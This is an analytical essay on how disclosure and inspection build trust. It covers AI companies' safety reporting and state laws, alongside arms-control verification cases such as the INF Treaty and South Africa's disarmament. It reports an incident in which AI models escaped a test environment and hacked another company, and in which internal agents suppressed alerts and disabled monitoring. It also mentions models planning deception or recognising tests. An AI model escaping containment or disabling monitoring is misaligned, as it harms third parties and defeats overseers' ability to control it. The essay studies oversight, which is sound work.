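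Senders reported high numbers but often withheld low ones. Many receivers were not suspicious enough when a sender stayed silent, and they guessed too high. The senders' expectations about these guesses were accurate on average, so withholding low numbers was a sensible response. Receivers did better when they repeatedly learned which numbers the silent senders had withheld.

Real audiences seldom get that feedback. A regulator that inspects many companies may learn what refusals tend to conceal, but a member of the public who reads that a developer declined to comment will probably never find out what it had to hide. The experiment shows that unravelling can fail even when every other condition holds, but it used small sums and abstract numbers, so it doesn't show how suspicious a professional regulator would be.

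### What AI developers choose to disclose

Seven outside experts graded nine AI companies on their safety practices for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, collected public documents up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a 35-question survey. It sorted the evidence into 37 indicators across six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. The experts graded the domains they knew about, weighing the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

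Five companies answered the survey. On a scale where 4.0 is an A, they scored 2.66 (Anthropic), 2.28 (OpenAI), 2.01 (Google DeepMind), 1.32 (Meta) and 0.88 (Z.ai). The four that did not answer all scored lower: Alibaba Cloud 0.87, xAI 0.65, DeepSeek 0.47 and Mistral 0.33. Unravelling would produce this pattern, but the pattern is poor evidence that silent companies are less careful. Companies are scored partly on whether they answer, and their answers give reviewers more to credit. Z.ai also scored only 0.01 higher than Alibaba Cloud.

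The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. Its reviewers disagreed over how to handle this when judging how some of the lower-scoring companies treat whistleblowers. Some found "not much to evaluate", while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation there. An audience that followed Grossman and Milgrom would give a company that reveals so little no credit for the absence of reports.

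Some of the silence has an innocent explanation. The institute did not grade companies on how well they protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because companies rarely disclose this. Even a company with excellent security has good reason to keep the details private, since they could help thieves. Chinese companies also make fewer voluntary commitments, which the institute thinks may partly reflect how regulation works in China. Their silence towards an American survey may therefore be weaker evidence against them than the same silence from an American company.

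Other gaps are closer to Dye's case. Human uplift trials are controlled experiments that test whether AI makes people better at causing harm. None of the nine companies had run one on the models the institute assessed, and a company that never runs a trial has no bad result to withhold. But the institute reports the missing trials as a finding, so readers can at least count them against the companies.

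Disclosure can count against the party that makes it, as it did for OpenAI. OpenAI was the only company to explain how its outside testing related to its internal use of new models, and it admitted that the testing finished only after "some period of broad internal use". The institute recommended that OpenAI evaluate these risks earlier and made no such recommendation to the other eight companies. A suspicious audience would assume that the companies that gave no explanation did no better.

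The companies' statements also fail the condition that parties can't falsify evidence, because the institute could not verify individual claims and had to assume that official reports were truthful. A company may even be able to hide its refusal. In the pilot run by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, companies could leave without anyone announcing it.

### How compulsion changes the inference

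When the law requires developers to publish safety reports, publishing one is no longer a good sign in itself, because careless developers must do it too. Refusing becomes a worse sign, because the developer is risking a penalty to withhold information. If the law also requires developers to assess their risks, they can't easily claim to have nothing to disclose.

Outsiders can often spot a missing document without any access to the company. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI may have broken California's AI safety law by not publishing risk assessments it had committed to publish, including for "loss of control" dangers (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Anyone could check whether OpenAI had published the assessments, but whether omitting them broke the law is a legal question.

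A false document is much harder to catch, so deterrence depends on both the chance of exposure and the size of the penalty. Suppose a party gains G from a false claim and pays a penalty P if the truth reaches the audience, which happens with probability c·d·r. If it cares only about its average gain, it will be deterred when:

c·d·r × P > G

If the chance of a penalty is 0.36, as in the earlier example, the penalty must be about 2.8 times the gain to deter the company. Better access and a more dependable observer raise that chance to 0.77, and the penalty then needs to be only 1.3 times the gain. In either case, the company would not be deterred if a court only took back the gain. At 0.36, it would still keep 64% of the gain on average.

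Penalties also make clean reports more convincing, because fewer parties violate. Imagine 100 developers whose gains from cheating are spread evenly between zero and $10 million. With a penalty of $10 million and c·d·r at 0.36, the expected penalty is $3.6 million, so the 36 developers that would gain less than that comply. The other 64 cheat, about 41 of them get false clean reports, and only 47% of clean reports are correct. If the penalty rises to $20 million and the inspection stays the same, 72 developers comply and about 18 of the 28 cheaters pass, so 80% of clean reports are correct.

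Investigators can also compel evidence after something goes wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. California opened a formal investigation and in late September subpoenaed OpenAI for evidence (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November the state sued OpenAI, alleging a public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

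The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes the complaint as saying that the full extent of OpenAI's violations is unknown because of its "lack of transparency and misrepresentations". OpenAI replied that it had published detailed technical and independent reports on the incident. The attorney general also cited OpenAI's own disclosure that its internal agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Other developers may conclude that prosecutors could use their disclosures against them. In the example above, if the risk of a lawsuit raised the cost of disclosure from 15 to 25, the cut-off for staying silent would rise from 30 to 50. A legal duty to disclose can prevent developers from withholding information, but only the information it covers.

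### What the laws make visible

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, was the first of three similar state laws. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while giving public bodies the power to verify their claims. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. New York's RAISE Act is similar.

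| Instrument | What companies must show | Who sees it | From when | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, a report on each new frontier model, serious incidents, and summaries of risks from internal use | The public sees the framework and model reports; the state's emergency services office receives the rest | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | A safety framework and serious incidents | The public sees the framework; the state receives incident reports | 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
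| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Technical documents, risk assessments and serious incidents | Mainly the European Commission's AI Office | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House Accord | Whether internal controls work | An outside auditor and a committee of the company's board | Signed on 29 September 2026 | None |

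SB 53 addresses several of the obstacles to unravelling. It requires risk assessments, which reduces doubt about whether a company has anything to disclose. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. It protects staff who report dangers, which gives the state another way to learn of false statements.

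The fines look small beside the possible gains. If c·d·r is 0.36, a fine of $1 million deters a false statement only when the company would gain less than $360,000 from it. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in a little over six hours. Even if exposure were certain, the threshold would rise only to $1 million per violation. Lost customers and other lawsuits may cost the company far more than the fine. The California suit, for instance, asks the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices it describes.

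Illinois' SB 315 goes beyond SB 53 by requiring independent audits. An audit can raise coverage and detection because an outsider compares the company's records with its claims. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers warned that such duties will matter only if governments enforce them rigorously and companies do not treat them as a formality.

SB 53 may also leave gaps in what companies must monitor. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI asked the state to require developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another company's security. The Hugging Face attack happened during testing, before any public release, when outsiders can usually see the least.

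European law allows much larger fines. A company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million, which at 0.36 would deter false claims worth up to €216 million. The Commission can also demand documents and access to a model. The voluntary Code of Practice offers companies one way to show that they meet the Act's duties. Signatories send their safety frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, but the public may see only summaries. Citizens must therefore rely largely on the regulator's enforcement to know whether a developer is careful.

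Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July, would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. One of its two sponsors has since proposed letting stricter state laws survive, although Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted in late November that the full revised text was not yet public. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) add in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the new version would reportedly require disclosures and audits where AI systems help build their successors.

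### The voluntary White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord's four layers of control, under which each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have a committee of independent directors oversee the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method.

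Each company can choose its own auditor and negotiate what the auditor sees. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, says AI companies have "all the bargaining power" over outside evaluators and that changing this would require legal mandates.

Signing the accord reveals little about a company's practices. Anthropic, which scored highest in the AI Safety Index, signed it, and so did xAI, which received a failing grade and had not answered the survey. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord morally binding, but the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. A company that breaks its promise may still face a penalty under older laws, since California's suit against OpenAI treats public safety promises as potentially deceptive.

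The promise should also make a later refusal more damaging, because a company that has agreed to an audit can't plausibly say that it has no results to show. But outsiders have to notice the refusal first. Under the four layers, the auditor's findings go to the company's board and no one is required to publish them, so a company could receive a bad report, or put off hiring an auditor, without the public finding out.

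## What observation gives away to a rival

A party that keeps inspectors out may be hiding a violation, or it may be protecting legitimate secrets. An inspector who enters a military base to look for banned weapons also sees how well guarded the base is and how many of its aircraft can fly. A state that has kept all its promises might still not want a rival's officers to learn these things.

An inspector who sees more gets better evidence of compliance, but a rival may also learn more that it can use. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the transparency–security trade-off. They argue that it is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons.

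### A model of inspection between rivals

In Coe and Vaynman's model, two states bargain repeatedly over something they both want. State B may try to arm, and state A wants to prevent it. Each attempt costs B an amount k and succeeds with probability λ. A can respond with war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own, and the model treats all three as a single costly conflict. B chooses whether to admit inspectors. Without them, A has only its spies and satellites. Inspections make A more likely to detect an attempt to arm, but A also learns things that would help it in a conflict.

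B has a reason to keep inspectors out even when its plan to arm is no secret. Coe and Vaynman point out in their online appendix that without a deal, A already knows B will try to arm. In that case, B stays closed only because openness would weaken it in a conflict.

Under a deal, B agrees not to arm and A gives it a larger share of what they are bargaining over. The deal has to meet two requirements. The transparency requirement is that B must not gain by cheating in secret:

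δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here τ is the chance that A detects a failed attempt (a successful one is visible to everyone), and δ is the value of a payoff next period relative to the same payoff now. S is the two sides' combined gain from the deal compared with its collapse, and G is how much better off B would be newly armed than punished. The left side is the most that B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it expects to gain.

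The security requirement is that A must not gain by using what its inspectors have learned to start a conflict:

δW + δ[λN + (1 − λ)C] − k ≤ δ/(1 − δ)

W is the value to A of a conflict while B is open to inspection. The other terms on the left are B's expected payoff from expelling the inspectors and trying to arm, where N is its payoff if the attempt works and C is its payoff if it fails. The right side is the value of peace from the next period on. If the two sides' alternatives are together worth more than peace, no division of the benefits of peace will satisfy both.

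An invented example shows how the requirements can clash. Let δ be 0.99, which makes lasting peace worth 100 in total. Without a deal there is a conflict worth 50 to A and 45 to B, or 75 to B if it is newly armed. An attempt to arm lowers B's payoff by 0.5 and works one time in ten, and A can't detect a failed attempt without inspectors. Suppose that inspecting thoroughly enough to detect every attempt also shifts 10 points of the conflict's value from B to A, and that less thorough inspection shifts proportionately less. Deterring B then takes a detection rate of at least 57%, but A can be trusted to keep the deal only if the rate is 25% or lower, so no level of inspection meets both requirements. If full inspection shifted only 2 points, any detection rate above about 46% would support a deal.

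Coe and Vaynman show that if inspection revealed nothing useful in a conflict, states A and B could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. B could open up until A was sure to catch any cheating. Distrust would then call for more inspection, but it would not prevent an agreement.

How much verification conflicts with military secrecy depends on the weapon and on what else is nearby. Plants that make the explosive material for nuclear weapons are large, few in number and slow to produce it, so inspectors can monitor them without visiting many other sites. Turning that material into a bomb takes less space and can pass for conventional explosives testing, so inspectors would need access to many military bases. This may be why the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included extensive monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but none of the bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives.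 Inspectors at those bases might have learned where to aim in a future attack.

In the model, both sides know how much an inspection would give away, so A never misunderstands why B refuses. Real governments can misread a refusal, as American officials did when they took Iraq's obstruction of inspectors as proof of hidden weapons.

### What states agreed to limit

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build and were hard to hide, so spies and newspapers could count them. The British Admiralty considered inspection "clearly unnecessary" for checking the number of ships or the size of their guns. Small breaches of the tonnage limits might go unnoticed but would not matter much. The Washington and London naval treaties restrained competition in these ships until the mid-1930s without inspections.

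Aircraft were harder to limit because a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. Governments knew that inspection could solve this problem, since the Allies had closely supervised Germany's disarmament after the First World War and even the strict French admitted that it had worked. France insisted on inspections for any deal on land or air forces, but Britain resisted them. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material were dangerously low, which was acceptable only as long as other countries didn't know. British ministers worried especially about France, which Britain had promised to defend against Germany, because inspectors would have shown the French how little that promise was worth. Britain therefore had a reason to refuse inspections whether or not it meant to respect the limits.

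American and Soviet officials faced the same problem after 1945. In a 1951 estimate, the CIA observed that more thorough inspection would make concealment harder for the Soviet Union but would expose more American secrets. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles, bombers and missile defences, with inspectors on both sides' territory. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately decided they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own factories either. The SALT I agreement of 1972 was similar but needed no inspectors, because satellites had become good enough to count missile launchers. Satellites could not count the missiles themselves, so the agreement limited silos and submarines instead.

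The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty needed inspectors because it banned missiles on mobile launchers, which could move at night without satellites detecting them. The United States had first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". Critics called this the "Fruit Loops" proposal, since Soviet inspectors could have demanded to see the factory that made the breakfast cereal. American agencies eventually realised that they couldn't accept such inspections themselves, and the negotiators settled on narrower ones. Soviet political leaders came to believe that their generals opposed inspection mainly to hide disorder in the armed forces. When the Politburo discussed inspections of conventional forces in 1986, the head of the General Staff objected that foreigners would "see all that shame", but he was outvoted.

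### Distrust and lack of interest

Distrust does not explain these choices well. The same governments distrusted one another over battleships and bombers in the same years, yet they limited only the battleships. Egel and Vaynman (2021) also point out in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* that the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT I during a thaw in relations but negotiated the INF Treaty when relations were tense. The Soviet Union accepted inspections in Antarctica in 1959, where they posed no threat to its other military secrets. This suggests that it did not oppose all inspection on principle.

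Lack of interest in an agreement is harder to rule out. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge in a footnote that a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union behind in numbers of weapons. It therefore had reason to refuse regardless of what inspectors might have seen, so we can't tell how much the satellites mattered by comparing the freeze with SALT I. The interwar evidence is better because the British objections come from confidential papers, where ministers and admirals had little need to invent excuses. Public positions are much less reliable, since the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would have considered unsafe for itself, expecting the Soviet Union to refuse and look bad.

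Coe and Vaynman also have to judge how severe the trade-off was from what officials believed at the time, and a government that wants a deal for other reasons may persuade itself that inspection is safe. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader from 1985, had several reasons to want a deal, so it is hard to tell how far the new view of inspection caused the INF Treaty. The arms races in Coe and Vaynman's cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't show how much of the racing the trade-off caused. Their evidence is most persuasive about which weapons states limited and how they checked the limits, and weaker on whether states would have made more deals if inspection had given nothing away.

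### Capabilities that lose their value once shown

A new tank still works after an enemy has learned about it, but a method of disabling the enemy's missiles may not. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, call such methods clandestine capabilities. In the 1960s, for example, the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret so that the Soviet Union would not make them quieter. A spy ring then gave the secret away, and the United States took years to recover some of the tracking ability it had lost.

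A state can't easily use such a capability to deter anyone, because a rival may dismiss an unproven claim as a bluff, and proof may help the rival defeat the capability. Japan faced the same difficulty before the war of 1904.

In *Conceal or Reveal*, Green and Long (2020) suggest that before revealing a capability, governments should consider whether they could replace it and how easily the rival could counter it. When Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the United States published intercepted Soviet military conversations to show that Moscow was lying. It had other ways to listen, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist a costly change to their communications. By contrast, the United States is said to have kept quiet about CANOPY WING, an alleged programme to disrupt Soviet military command, because the Soviet Union could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily.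 Green and Long conclude that states in a long peacetime rivalry are more likely to reveal capabilities that they could duplicate and that the rival may struggle to counter.

If states behave this way, the capabilities they show are a poor sample of the ones they have. A rival that counts only the capabilities it has seen will tend to miss those that would be easiest to counter. What it sees may also mislead it, since states can reveal things in order to deceive. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* describes disclosures meant to make competitors spend money defending against something they only partly understand.

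Proving a capability doesn't always require explaining how it works. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, suggests that a navy could convince others that it can hit ships at a certain distance while keeping its missile's technical details secret. Inspectors can likewise check a result without seeing the method behind it.

### Managed access

Managed access lets inspectors into a sensitive place but limits what they can see or measure there. In 1984, American agencies argued about how much access a chemical weapons treaty should give inspectors to government sites. The Office of the Secretary of Defense supported "unimpeded" access to all of them. The intelligence agencies, the Joint Chiefs and the State Department objected that the Soviet Union could then enter secret facilities unrelated to chemical weapons just by making a complaint.

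The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, lets one member demand an inspection of another but allows the host to limit what inspectors see. The host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also limit the testing of samples to whether they contain chemicals on the treaty's lists, or ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random to inspect. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that it is complying.

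A clean result means that inspectors found no banned activity in the rooms and samples they examined. They must still trust that the covers hide only legitimate secrets and that the host did not clean up before they arrived. Choosing buildings at random helps, because the host can't know in advance which ones to clear. It is uncertain how well this works against a determined violator, since no member demanded such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

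### The factory gate at Votkinsk

The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which a factory at Votkinsk in the Urals was still assembling. According to the Federation of American Scientists' online history *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the missiles had similar first stages and left the factory in similar canisters and railcars. The SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long and the SS-25's was 3.07 metres. American inspectors therefore had to detect this 20-centimetre difference inside a closed canister without learning too much about a missile the Soviet Union was allowed to keep.

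The treaty allowed up to 30 inspectors to live beside the factory and watch its gate day and night for up to 13 years, but they could not enter it. They could patrol the perimeter and could weigh, measure and X-ray any railcar big and heavy enough to carry a banned missile. Eight times a year, they could choose a missile and look inside its opened canister. A nurse who worked there as an inspector recalled that they lived on about 2.5 acres and had to ask a day ahead for permission to leave. Soviet inspectors had a similar post outside a former rocket motor plant in Utah.

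The first American team arrived in July 1988, but its X-ray machine, CargoScan, was not in regular use until the end of March 1990. According to FAS, the last dispute over it peaked that month, when Soviet officials, who had not yet accepted that the machine was ready, refused to let the Americans scan a railcar. The railcar sat under American guard for more than a week before the officials took it away and sent out two more without scans. The American secretary of state protested to the Soviet foreign minister, and experts from both countries spent five days at Votkinsk agreeing on new procedures. Lifflander (2015) calls the episode a rare low point in carrying out the treaty. Soviet officials later complained that the images were several centimetres larger than the agreement allowed.

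Without X-rays, the inspectors depended heavily on opening canisters. Suppose the factory had shipped 80 missiles a year (an invented figure). Eight random inspections would have had a 10% chance of finding a disguised SS-20 if there had been one, and a 67% chance of finding at least one if there had been ten. The inspections could therefore discourage the Soviet Union from rebuilding a large force.

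With the scanner working, the inspectors could be fairly sure that no SS-20 was leaving through the gate. They still had to trust that nobody was assembling one at another site, although satellites and other inspections gave some protection. American officials knew that the Soviet Union could hide some violations, and they accepted the risk.

The right to inspect also expired. The Acronym Institute counts 1,391 inspections under the treaty between 1988 and 2001, 851 of them by the United States. After that, each side could monitor the other only by its own means. RUSI's *The Role of Verification in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Dispute* cites this gap in explaining why the two countries could later accuse each other of violations without any agreed way to inspect on site.

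### Information barriers

CargoScan gave inspectors a picture, but even a small picture of a nuclear warhead could reveal how to build one. An information barrier keeps the measurements hidden and shows the inspector only the answer to an agreed question. A radiation detector might check whether a sealed container holds plutonium suitable for weapons, and whether there is more than an agreed amount. A computer compares the readings with the agreed values and turns on a green light if they match or a red one if they don't.

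A green light shows that the object has the agreed properties, but not that it is a working warhead, because a lump of plutonium of the right kind and size could also pass. Both sides also have to trust the device. The inspector may fear that the host has built in a secret switch that turns the light green, and the host may fear that the inspector has hidden a memory chip that stores the readings.

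The two sides can reduce both risks by designing a simple device together and making several copies. If the host supplies ten, the inspector can pick one at random for the measurement and take the other nine apart. If the host has tampered with one device, there is a 10% chance that the inspector will use it and a 90% chance that the inspector will take it apart. Tampering with more devices raises the chance that the inspector will use a compromised one, but it also guarantees that the inspector will take at least one apart. This works only if the inspector can recognise tampering and the host can't alter the chosen device afterwards.

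### Zero-knowledge warhead checks

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston applied the idea to weapons in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014). Their method compares an object with a genuine warhead by passing neutrons through each and counting how many reach different points on the other side. Normally those counts would form a picture of the warhead's insides.

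To prevent this, the host secretly sets a starting count on each detector before the test. Suppose a genuine warhead lets 300 neutrons through to one detector. The host starts that detector at 700, so it should read about 1,000 afterwards. The host chooses the other starting counts the same way, so a genuine warhead produces the same total on every detector, apart from random variation, and the readings no longer form a picture of it. If the host substitutes a fake that lets 450 neutrons through to the first detector, that detector reads about 1,150 and the inspector sees that something is wrong.

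The host might cheat by choosing starting counts that suit the fake. The inspector therefore asks for two sets of detectors and decides at random which to use on the known warhead and which on the object under test. If one set suits the fake, there is an even chance that the inspector will use it on the real warhead and see a mismatch. After five rounds, with new detectors each round, the host's chance of escaping detection is one in 32.

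A successful test shows that the two objects are alike in the ways the neutrons can measure, and an honest host gives away almost nothing else. Only a mismatch produces a revealing pattern. The inspector must still be confident that the comparison warhead is genuine, perhaps because the inspector chose it from a missile on active duty. In 2016, Sébastien Philippe and colleagues showed that the technique could distinguish arrangements of metal cubes, a much simpler task than testing real warheads under a treaty.

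### Trade secrets that are also evidence about AI risk

AI developers face a commercial form of the trade-off, because some of the information that would help an outsider judge how dangerous a model is would also help a competitor copy it or an attacker misuse it.

| What the developer keeps secret | What it can show about risk | What others could gain from it | A narrower view | What the evaluator must still trust |
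|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | What the model can do without its safeguards | The model itself | Testing on the developer's computers, without taking a copy | That this is the model the developer uses or sells |
| Training data and methods | Whether the model studied dangerous material, or training rewarded it for cheating | A recipe for a similar model | Searches for agreed topics that return only totals | That the searches cover all the data |
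| The reasoning a model writes before it answers | Signs that it planned to deceive or recognised a test | Examples for training a rival model | Reading a random sample on site | That the sample is complete and the text reflects how the model reached its answer |
| The design of filters against misuse | How an attacker might get past them | Instructions for doing so | Attacking the filters and reporting how often this works | That the public version has the same filters |

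A model's weights are like the battlefield secrets in Green and Long's examples in that a developer can't take them back once a rival has them. Filters are more like a capability that an enemy can counter. A developer may be able to prove that its filters stop most attacks, but publishing exactly how they work could help attackers get around them, and the proof would then be out of date.

Records of safety practice usually contain less that a competitor could use than weights or training methods do, so trade secrecy is a weaker reason to withhold them. The date of a test or the name of the manager who approved a release would do little to help another company build a better model. But a test report may also describe how the developer got the best performance from its model. The redactions that California's SB 53 permits are one way to separate this information from the safety record.

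Regulators and independent evaluators also don't normally compete with the developer. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could in principle remove the trade-off for states by reporting only whether each was complying. Both sides would have to trust it to report violations and keep everything else secret. That trust should be easier to establish between companies than between rival states, because a company can sue an evaluator that leaks its secrets. But a lawsuit can't undo the leak, and an evaluator may later work for a competitor or suffer a break-in.

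A developer can therefore have good reason to refuse one kind of access but not every kind. If it keeps the design of its filters secret but lets an independent evaluator attack them, outsiders can learn little from the secrecy about how well the filters work. If it refuses that test too, the need to protect the design doesn't explain the refusal, and outsiders have more reason to suspect that the filters are weak.

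## What internal records can prove about capability and safety

If the developer agrees to the test and the evaluator spends a month attacking its filters and reading its logs, the evaluator then has to decide what the findings show about the model and the company. Even an accurate result can mislead people who don't know how the evaluator ran the test.

### Presence and absence

A run of failures puts an upper bound on a model's likely success rate at a task, but it can't prove that the model is unable to do the task. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing 300 attempts in a row, so after 300 straight failures an evaluator can be fairly confident that the success rate is below 1%. More generally, n failures in a row rule out success rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence.

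A rate just under 1% could still be far too high if the task is dangerous and thousands of people can attempt it. The calculation also applies only to attempts like the 300 in the test. Someone who gives the model better instructions or tools, or trains it further, may succeed much more often.

Inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, faced the same problem in the early 1990s. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of conversations published by the American national laboratory PNNL, former inspectors recall debating whether a "correct" declaration was also a "complete" one. They decided that a declaration is correct if the state has everything it lists, and complete if the state has nothing else. Inspectors can check correctness by weighing what is in the store, but they need evidence about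 the rest of the country to check completeness.

An evaluator can test every model on an AI developer's list and still not know whether the developer has trained others.

### Procedure and outcome

Records can show that a company followed its rules, but not that the rules were good enough. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose independent audits of the leading AI companies. In one of their hypothetical examples, auditors confirm that a company followed its "release gate", the checks a model must pass before release. This would be good evidence of discipline, but the checks might still have missed some danger.

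Auditors can also be right about what they examined and wrong about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways to make one:

- The auditors examine the main product while the company runs other models with fewer safeguards, such as internal research versions.
- The company changes the system after the audit, perhaps by giving it a new tool or relaxing a filter.
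- Parts that are safe separately become dangerous together. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat might still help to cause harm when other software links many of its actions together.
- The public product is secure but the model weights are not, so a thief could run the model without any of the safeguards that the auditors tested.

A safe outcome can also be impossible to prove if it was reached through a bad procedure. Iraq had no nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme left in 2003 but could not prove this, and the United States invaded to remove one. South Africa, which had built nuclear bombs, was much more successful in convincing others that it had given them up.

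### South Africa's operating records

In *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, Kelley (2023), an American weapons engineer who inspected both countries for the IAEA, compares the two cases. He writes that South Africa built seven nuclear explosive devices and had secretly dismantled them by 1991. It then joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and declared a large stock of highly enriched uranium. The treaty did not require it to say what the uranium had been for, but the IAEA still had to find out whether the declared stock was complete.

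An enrichment plant takes in natural uranium, of which about 0.7% is the isotope U-235, and separates it into enriched uranium and depleted uranium. All the U-235 that goes in should come out in one or the other. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) explains that when inspectors compared the U-235 going in and coming out of the plant that had made the bomb material, the amounts did not match. A possible reason was that the managers had measured the enriched uranium carefully but had no formal programme for checking their measurements of the depleted uranium, because it was worth so little.

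An invented example shows how much this could matter. A plant that takes in 100 tonnes of natural uranium receives about 700 kg of U-235. If nearly all the uranium leaves as depleted uranium containing 0.4% U-235, about 400 kg leaves with it, and the other 300 kg should be in the enriched product. But if the depleted uranium really contains 0.38%, the plant has made enriched uranium containing another 20 kg of U-235. The IAEA treats 25 kg as roughly enough for a bomb.

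The inspectors therefore turned to other records, comparing the plant's electricity use with its logs of which stages were running, its registers of material going in and out, and its transfers to other plants. These records agreed with one another and with the production South Africa had declared over 15 years. The inspectors spot-checked the whole period and looked more closely at times when production had risen or fallen.

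The rules required South Africa to keep the records for only five years, but luckily many went back to the mid-1970s. When AI developers redact documents, California's SB 53 likewise requires them to keep the full text for five years, which might not be long enough if questions arise later.

The inspectors also had to check that the records were real. South Africa let them sample the paper and ink, and agencies in several countries independently confirmed the dates. One inspector, who had reconstructed the plant's operations with a hand calculator, said he had never doubted the records because he came to recognise the habits of the people who kept them. His impression is weaker evidence than the ink tests. But a forger would also have had to make the electricity figures, the logs and the uranium in the store agree, and staff had little reason to falsify figures they used to run the plant.

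In September 1992 the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence that South Africa's declared stock was incomplete. Its inspectors had also visited Vastrap, an air force target range in the Kalahari Desert, where they saw a building with a large concrete ramp but found no evidence of a nuclear test. Six months later, as von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos recount, President de Klerk announced that South Africa had built nuclear weapons. Vastrap had been a test site, and inspectors later filled the hole drilled there with sand and cement.

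The announcement did not contradict either finding, because the first was about how much uranium South Africa had and the second was only about whether there were signs of a test. Neither ruled out the weapons programme that South Africa had once had. An inspector recalled that the agency would have had to raise the matter itself if South Africa had not, since there was far more enriched uranium than its research reactor could explain.

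After the announcement, South Africa invited the IAEA to visit anything connected with the weapons. It withheld the names of foreign suppliers and information about how its armed forces would have delivered the bombs, but Kelley does not think this hindered the inspection. Accounts differ on how much paperwork survived. Kelley writes that South Africa had destroyed most of its records along with the weapons. In PNNL's conversations, another inspector recalls four days of checking numbered parts from each bomb against records in a vault, and says trucks then took the papers into the desert to be burned.

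The question would now be hard to settle. According to Kelley, the IAEA lost its files on the daily work in South Africa in the late 1990s, and somebody shredded the ones that turned up in 2008. Anyone checking the inspectors' conclusion must rely mostly on summaries and memories.

### Iraq's missing evidence

After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council required it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles, and let inspectors verify this. Economic sanctions would continue until the Council was satisfied. According to the Belfer Center's *Cheater's Dilemma*, a notice for a seminar by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, Iraq secretly destroyed its weapons that summer. In a later lecture, Braut-Hegghammer (2023) says Saddam Hussein, the Iraqi leader, admitted after his capture that destroying weapons without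 UN supervision had been a mistake.

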